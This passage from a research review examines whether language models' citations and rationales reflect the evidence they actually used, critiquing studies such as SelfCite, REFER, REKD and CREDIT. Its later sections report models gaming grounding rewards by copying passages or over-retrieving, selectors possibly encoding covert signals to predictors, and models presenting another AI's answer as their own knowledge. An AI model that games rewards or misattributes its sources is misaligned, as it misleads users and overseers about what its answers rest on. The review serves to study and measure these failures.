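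Many parts in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the decision. Disrupting one attention head, a part that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any single part usually recovered only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must all hold before the model cites. Later layers combine the signals at the answer and raise the bracket's score relative to the period's.

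Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question. Their choice of documents leaves room for doubt, because the relevant document both named Uganda and gave its capital, while a randomly chosen replacement would normally do neither. A document such as "Uganda became independent in 1962" names the country without giving its capital. If the model cited that document when answering "Kampala", the case for name matching would be much stronger.

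They also changed the strength of the parts they had found. Increasing the strength of one set by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations. Reducing another set to 0.6 of its normal strength removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents (69%), but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 87%.

Strengthening the same parts had some effect on 6,808 multi-document questions from HotpotQA. At normal strength, the model answered four questions correctly while citing exactly the right documents. At 1.3 times that strength it did so for 124, only 1.8% of the total. Some near misses were formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using a marker.

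These interventions show that the parts influence whether the model cites. They don't make a citation more faithful, because the same signal can lead the model to cite a document it didn't use. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the parts across the full set of simple questions, citations to irrelevant documents also became slightly more common.

### Whether citing and answering are separate

Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer word was not one of the main influences on the decision to cite. It should have been if the citation depended on taking the answer from the document, so they suggest that the citation can come from a process that runs in parallel with answering.

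This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they traced only how the model produced the citation, not how it produced "Kampala", so they couldn't check whether the two processes share parts. Some of their results suggest an overlap. Strengthening the parts involved in citing also raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 55% to 64%, and weakening them to remove bad citations slightly lowered accuracy on the simple questions. If the parts affected only citations, neither should have happened, unless the change in format made correct answers easier to detect.

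*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) provides weaker evidence that models can cite a source without using it. Llama-like models learned to put citation markers in suitable places, but when the experimenters removed a cited source, the models' claims showed no dependence on it. Redundant information could have hidden the source's influence in this test, but the result still shows that a model can learn the form of a citation without making its claims depend on the source.

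Even if completely separate processes produced the answer and the citation, some citations could still be faithful. One process could take a date from passage A while the other cited A because its names matched the question. The citation would then be accurate by luck, and it would be wrong whenever the best-matching passage was not the source of the answer.

### Why the published rates differ

The published rates run from about 1% to 57%, but they count different events.

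| | Models | Change to the passages | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Command R+ | Plant words from the answer | Cites the altered passage | Re-runs with the same statement | 12–57% |
| Khan and Bhuyan | Qwen2.5 7B | Plant words from the answer | Matching sentence cites the altered passage, minus the control | All cited sentences tested | 2.9–14.8% |
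| Abbas and colleagues | Five Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B | Replace a value with a false one | Answer repeats the old value | Cases the test could decide | 1.2–15.7% |

In the table, Khan and Bhuyan's range is for uncited passages, and Abbas and colleagues' is for ASQA. Abbas and colleagues give two good reasons why their rates are lower than Wallat and colleagues'. First, planting detects a citation that the passage doesn't justify, while substitution detects an answer that doesn't follow the passages. Second, Wallat and colleagues' 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke bad citations, so it doesn't estimate how common they are. Their third reason, that true values left in passage titles had inflated their own early rates, is less convincing. Planting doesn't involve removing the true value, so the same leak could not have inflated Wallat and colleagues' results.

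The two planting studies' results differ partly because of the denominator. Wallat and colleagues left out re-runs in which the original statement didn't reappear, because they could no longer compare citations for it. Khan and Bhuyan object to this filter because, in their control runs, the four chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers with nothing planted. The words' reappearance therefore shows only that the model repeated itself. Counting every planting lowers Wallat and colleagues' figure from 57% to 39%.

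That is still well above the 14.0% that Khan and Bhuyan found on Natural Questions, which both studies used for their questions. For random passages, however, the two studies are close, at 9% and 10.8%. The number of citations allowed may account for part of the remaining difference. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage and keep the originals. Khan and Bhuyan's model had to replace the original citation to cite the altered passage. The models, retrieval methods and planted words also differed, and neither study varied these one at a time.

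The tests can disagree even for a single model. On QAMPARI, Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory in 3 of 124 cases, or 2.4%, while Khan and Bhuyan found that it followed planted words in 9.1%. The first rate is imprecise because it is based on three answers, but the two rates needn't match even if both were precise, because the model can take a new date from an edited passage and still cite whichever passage repeats the most words of the answer.

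## Training selectors on human evidence or on measured effects

Khan and Bhuyan tested search agents that had earned rewards mainly for correct answers, and the agents' citations hadn't clearly improved. A more direct approach is to reward the choice of evidence. Suppose a selector picks passage A as the evidence for the answer "1931". It could earn a reward because people marked A, because a stronger model also picked A, or because "1931" becomes less likely without A and stays likely with A alone. Agreement with people or a stronger model can't by itself establish what the reader used. Removing A tests the reader, but a reward based on removal has the same faults as deletion tests.

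### Matching human-marked evidence

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, combine human evidence with deletion tests. Their selector scores every word and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones. Training adjusts the selector and predictor together to lower a weighted sum of four losses:

1. The task loss measures the predictor's mistakes on the full text.
2. The sufficiency loss rises when the predictor does worse on the selected words alone than on the full text.
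3. The comprehensiveness loss falls when the predictor does worse on the text without the selected words.
4. The overlap loss penalizes the selector for disagreeing with the words people marked.

Suppose the predictor's loss is 0.2 on the full text, 0.3 on the selected words and 0.5 on the rest. The sufficiency difference is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the comprehensiveness difference is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Training lowers both until they reach a set limit. Because the selector either keeps or drops each word, REFER has to estimate the gradient of these choices. It shifts the word scores using the predictor's gradient and compares the selections before and after the shift.

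REFER's task loss uses the full text, so unlike a select-then-predict system, REFER does not guarantee that unselected text is excluded from the prediction. The table shows the results when Ghasemi Madani and Minervini added only the two deletion losses, only the overlap loss, or all three. Lower sufficiency scores are better. The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for e-SNLI.

| Dataset | Added losses | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Overlap (F1) | Task score |
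|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Deletion | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.38 | 63.2 |
| CoS-E | Overlap | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.70 | 61.4 |
| CoS-E | All three | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.69 | 64.2 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.44 | 90.7 |
| e-SNLI | Overlap | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.79 | 87.8 |
| e-SNLI | All three | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.81 | 91.1 |

On CoS-E, adding human evidence to the deletion losses raised the selected words' overlap with those people chose from 0.38 to 0.69, but comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the selected words affects the answer, fell by more than half. On e-SNLI, there was almost no conflict between the two measures, perhaps because the words people mark there usually determine the label. For example, when one sentence describes a man pushing a cart and the other a woman smoking, a person and a predictor need much the same words to identify the contradiction.

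The paper's abstract also reports a 3% gain on CoS-E in a score that combines faithfulness, overlap and accuracy. The detailed results don't support this, since REFER scores 0.808 with all three losses and UNIREX, a system from 2022, scores 0.813.

REFER's rationales were less useful when the predictor made a mistake. Sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.049 for correct predictions and 0.157 for wrong ones, while overlap with human evidence fell only from 0.80 to 0.70. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini conclude that the model doesn't rely strongly on the selected words when it is wrong. But comprehensiveness barely changed (0.331 and 0.306), so the words still mattered. They were less able to reproduce the mistake alone, which suggests that the mistake also depended on other text that a developer would want to see.

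Better rationale scores also didn't stop the predictor from relying on shortcuts. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, such as "The judges admired the doctors" and "The doctors admired the judges". With the extra losses, sufficiency on HANS improved from 0.305 to 0.071, but accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.1%.

### Agreement without use

A selector's overlap with human marks can rise without the predictor using the evidence any more than before. Suppose there are 100 questions like the one about the bridge, each with one passage that people marked. The predictor uses the marked passage for 30 of them and answers the other 70 from memory. A separate selector picks the marked passage for 40 questions. After training on the human marks, it picks that passage for 95, but the predictor still uses it for only 30.

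Overlap has more than doubled, but changing the date in the marked passages would still change only 30 answers, because training did not change the predictor. If the selector and predictor share a network, training the selector may also change the predictor, but it will not necessarily make the predictor use the marked passages more.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) applies a similar reward to scientific citations. A small language model reads a passage from a published paper, searches for the work the human author cited, and earns a reward for finding it. This is a sensible way to train a search tool, but the model didn't write the passage, so the reward can't measure what influenced the text.

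### Recovering the question from the rationale

Ghoshal, Iyer and colleagues (2022) use no human-marked evidence in *QUASER*. They require the selected sentences to support both predicting the answer and reproducing the question.

The second task blocks a shortcut that the first allows. A selector trained only on answers may pass on text that happens to occur with a particular answer in the training data, whatever the question. In the bridge example, it might pass on a sentence naming the designer, from which the predictor guesses the decade. That sentence may not show that the question was about an opening date, and a comma or a single colored pixel would show even less.

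Requiring that the question can be reproduced from the selected sentences is less effective against a selector that passes on relevant text along with a code. "The bridge opened on a Sunday" would help to reproduce the question, but its position in the list of passages could still signal the year. This part of the score also depends only on what the sentences contain, so it would not change if the predictor produced the date without using them.

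### Copying a stronger model's selections

Many systems train on citations that a stronger model wrote. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that treats GPT's cited answers as good examples and a weaker model's as bad ones. In the paper's own method, each citation marker carries an average of the word representations in its document, so the marker reflects the document's content. Training rewards the model for choosing the same document as the labeled citation. The paper scores citation quality with an entailment model, which checks whether the cited document supports the answer but not whether it influenced the answer.

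REKD, the method in *Learn from A Rationalist*, instead copies selections between select-then-predict systems. A small student system learns from the correct labels and from a larger teacher's selections and predictions. For each word, a penalty measures how far the student's probability of keeping it is from the teacher's:

penalty = *t* log(*t*/*s*) + (1 − *t*) log((1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*))

Here *t* is the teacher's probability and *s* the student's. If the teacher keeps a word with probability 0.9, the penalty is 0.37 when the student's probability is 0.5 and 0.04 when it is 0.8. REKD applies this penalty to Gumbel-softmax gates and lowers the temperature during training, so the student learns to match soft probabilities first and firm keep-or-drop choices later.

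On film reviews, a small BERT that kept about 10% of the text improved from 88.1% to 90.6% accuracy with a teacher. A separate experiment on images, with about 15% of each image selected, identified the part of the method responsible. These are accuracies for the smallest student:

| What the student learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.7% |
| Its own earlier selections and predictions | 82.0% |
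| The teacher's predictions only | 65.0% |
| The teacher's selections only | 93.0% |
| The teacher's selections and predictions | 93.6% |

The selections account for nearly all of the gain. Whether they are faithful to the student depends on how the student uses them. In REKD, the student has its own selector, and its predictor receives only what that selector passes on, so the exclusion guarantee covers the student's selection even if the student learned to make it by imitation. The guarantee would not hold if the student read everything and the teacher's selection were displayed beside its answer, because those words helped a different network.

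If the teacher encodes its answer in the pattern of words it selects, a student trained to imitate those selections may learn the same code. *Learn from A Rationalist* acknowledges that select-then-predict systems remain open to covert signaling, and suggests that copying a validated teacher limits the student's freedom to invent a code. This helps only if the validation would have detected a code in the teacher.

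The paper argues against judging rationales by overlap with human evidence. If biased training data leads a model to diagnose cancer from a hospital's name, a rationale that reflects what the model used should include the name, though no doctor would mark it as evidence. The argument is sound, but the proposed alternative, measuring accuracy with a limited amount of text, has its own weakness, since L2X scored 96.0% with one pixel.

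### Rewarding necessity and sufficiency

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turn deletion tests into a reward for citations. The model first writes an answer in which each statement has a citation to numbered sentences. The method then works on one statement at a time:

1. Sample ten alternative citations for the statement, leaving its wording unchanged.
2. For each alternative, compute how likely the model is to write the statement when the cited sentences are missing, and when they are the only text supplied.
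3. Calculate the reward and keep the citation with the highest one.
4. To build this ability into the model, train it to prefer the improved citations to its original ones.

With *r* for the statement, *C* for all the text and *E* for the cited sentences, the two parts of the reward are

- necessity = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)
- sufficiency = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

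In the sum, the terms for the full text cancel, which leaves

reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose only passage A gives the bridge's date and the model doesn't know it. The model gives the statement a probability of 0.90 with all the passages, 0.09 without A and 0.81 with A alone. Necessity is log(0.90/0.09) = 2.3, sufficiency is log(0.81/0.90) = −0.1, and the reward is 2.2.

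Chuang and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to cite. They measured citation quality on five long-text tasks with an F1 score from 0 to 100. The score rose from 73.8 to 77.5 when they picked the best of ten citations, to 77.9 after preference training, and to 79.1 with both. On HotpotQA, picking citations by necessity alone raised the score from 64.1 to 66.6, and picking by sufficiency alone raised it to 67.0. Combining the two raised it to 68.8, so both contribute.

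GPT-4o produced these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statement. Chuang and colleagues say that SelfCite teaches a model to cite the sources it actually uses, and the reward is designed for that, but the reported gains are in citation correctness. Counterfactual substitution in the cited sentences would test the claim better.

### What the reward inherits

The reward is less informative when two passages give the same date and the model has partly memorized that date. The next table uses the confidences from the earlier deletion example, in which A and B both give 1931. The model's confidence is 92% with all four passages and 55% with none. We assume that D has no effect.

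| Passages cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.00 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| None | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.00 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

Citing A alone earns almost nothing because B keeps the answer in place. Citing both earns much more, whichever one the model used.

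The reward is smaller when the model can answer from memory, as is the drop in any deletion test. If the model knows the date well, small chance differences could decide which citation scores highest. Citing nothing scores higher than citing everything only if the passages make the statement less likely. The reward therefore gives a model no reason to leave out the citation when it answers from memory, although Wallat and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

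Citing all four passages earns the highest reward in the table because the formula doesn't penalize length. Chuang and colleagues noticed this tendency and excluded most candidates longer than 384 tokens. For preference training, they also added random nearby sentences to the original citations when these were shorter than the preferred ones, so that the model couldn't learn that longer is better. Without this step, the average citation grew from 105.7 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5, below the score before training.

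Like ContextCite, SelfCite leaves earlier statements in place when it removes text, so it may underestimate a passage's contribution to a statement that follows from an earlier one.

### Giving the writer only selected evidence

In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) control what a language model reads before it writes. Their system, EviGen, predicts medical outcomes, such as whether a child will be diagnosed with ADHD, from years of patient records. A trained network retrieves pieces of the record, computes the risk, and uses gradients to score how much each piece contributed. A language model then receives the highest-scoring pieces, their scores and the risk estimate. It writes an explanation with an exact quotation for each factor, and another model flags doubtful steps.

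Li and colleagues measure what they call faithfulness with 22 checks on each explanation. For each of five factors, they check that:

- the cited record exists;
- the quotation appears in it;
- the reasoning follows from the quotation;
- the reasoning adds no new facts.

Two more checks cover the overall summary. The first two checks on each factor use string matching, and GPT-4o performs the remaining checks from the explanation alone. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote explanations for predictions of death within a year, 58.8% passed every check with EviGen, compared with 13.7% with ordinary retrieval and 6.1% with the whole record. EviGen scored highest in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task.

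These 22 checks measure whether an explanation quotes accurately and reasons soundly from its quotations, so an explanation could pass them all with five genuine quotations that had no effect on the risk estimate. The language model can't have produced that estimate, because it received the number before it wrote anything. Its explanation that premature birth raises the risk of ADHD by altering brain development is medical background, not a description of the network's computation.

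In another experiment, Li and colleagues came closer to testing influence by giving the prediction network only five pieces of each record. Its AUROC for predicting death was 0.868 with the five highest-scoring pieces and 0.661 with the five that ordinary search ranked highest, compared with 0.871 for the normal system. So the scores identify useful evidence. But, as with *Tree-of-Evidence*, AUROC doesn't show whether each patient's predicted risk stayed the same. The experiment also didn't remove the five pieces from the full set, so it can't show whether the original prediction depended on them.

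### Higher rewards and worse evidence

Training directly on a test can weaken the link between the test and what it was supposed to measure. This happened on a small scale in SelfCite, where F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 with 2,000 training examples to 64.4 with 8,000, and the average citation grew to 195.2 tokens. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model had drifted away from its training data and picked up biases in the preferences. Three rounds of training on fresh examples worked better, with gains in each round.

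*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a more obvious shortcut. The reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages, so a model can raise it by copying sentences from the passages instead of answering in its own words. Every earlier training method the paper tested raised the reward, but two language models acting as judges preferred none of the resulting answers to the original model's. The paper proposes giving credit only for sentences the model wrote itself.

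An agent that does its own searching can also cheat through how much it retrieves. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) points out that it can retrieve so little that it has nothing to justify, or so much that something is bound to support its answer. The paper therefore rewards a correct answer only if the evidence score is high enough, and it penalizes each search.

REFER's deletion scores should be treated with similar caution, because REFER trains on them and Hsia and colleagues raised such scores without changing a model's predictions or explanations. REAL-X and the attacker from Liu and colleagues each block certain codes the selector could use to pass information to the predictor, but neither was designed to prevent deletion scores from being raised in this way.

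### Testing on evidence the training never included

A stronger check is to train a model on one set of interventions and test it on others. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains on six kinds of cue and tests on six others, though it studies a model's written reasoning rather than its choice of passages. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of citations. Its method, CREDIT, trains a model to end its answer with a line naming the information it relied on, or with "none".

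The labels come from the model's own behavior. Suppose the model answers 1931 after reading a passage that gives that year. Zhou and colleagues remove the passage and ask the question four more times. They label the passage influential if the model answers 1931 at most once and not influential if it does so three or four times, and they discard cases where it does so twice. They correct only the last line of the original answer and train the model on the result. Under this definition, the correct last line is "none" whenever the model would have given the same answer without the passage, even if it read the date there.

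The main measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of influential items that the model names and the share of non-influential items that it leaves out. Guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 when the information was a user's suggestion. GPT-5.5, for example, named the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it had changed the answer and in 23% of those where it hadn't.

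The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The full training covered suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers.

| Information supplied | In the full training? | Untrained | Trained on suggestions only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
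| Data attached to the question | No | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claim of expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system's instructions | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone made the model worse with tool outputs, because it had learned to name either a suggestion or nothing. The full training also helped with two of the three new types, but the gains shrank when Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts. For data attached to the question, the gain fell from 0.24 to 0.04.

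Another test used FaithEval, a set of science questions with passages that support a false answer. These passages were not in the training data, and they are longer and more varied than the ones that were. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 before training to between 0.77 and 0.84 across three training runs. The untrained model often classified a passage as affecting its answer when the passage had made no difference. Training mostly eliminated this error.

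This is good evidence that the training taught more than a fixed phrase. But false answers make the task easier, because a model that gives a false answer has usually taken it from the passage. With user suggestions, a simple rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and a similar rule might do well on FaithEval. Answers that agree with a suggestion are a harder test, since the rule gives the same result for all of them. On those answers, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

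When two sources disagreed, its score rose from 0.64 to 0.75, but the trained Qwen models named another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where that answer was the influential source. Zhou and colleagues read 50 omissions from their tests, and in 32 of them the model presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues tested their models on new passages, but they removed information both to create the training labels and to score the results. A model trained this way could output "none" for a passage that agrees with the answer it has memorized, yet answer 1957 if someone changes the date in that passage to 1957. Testing the trained models with such substitutions would show how often removal and substitution disagree about a passage's influence.
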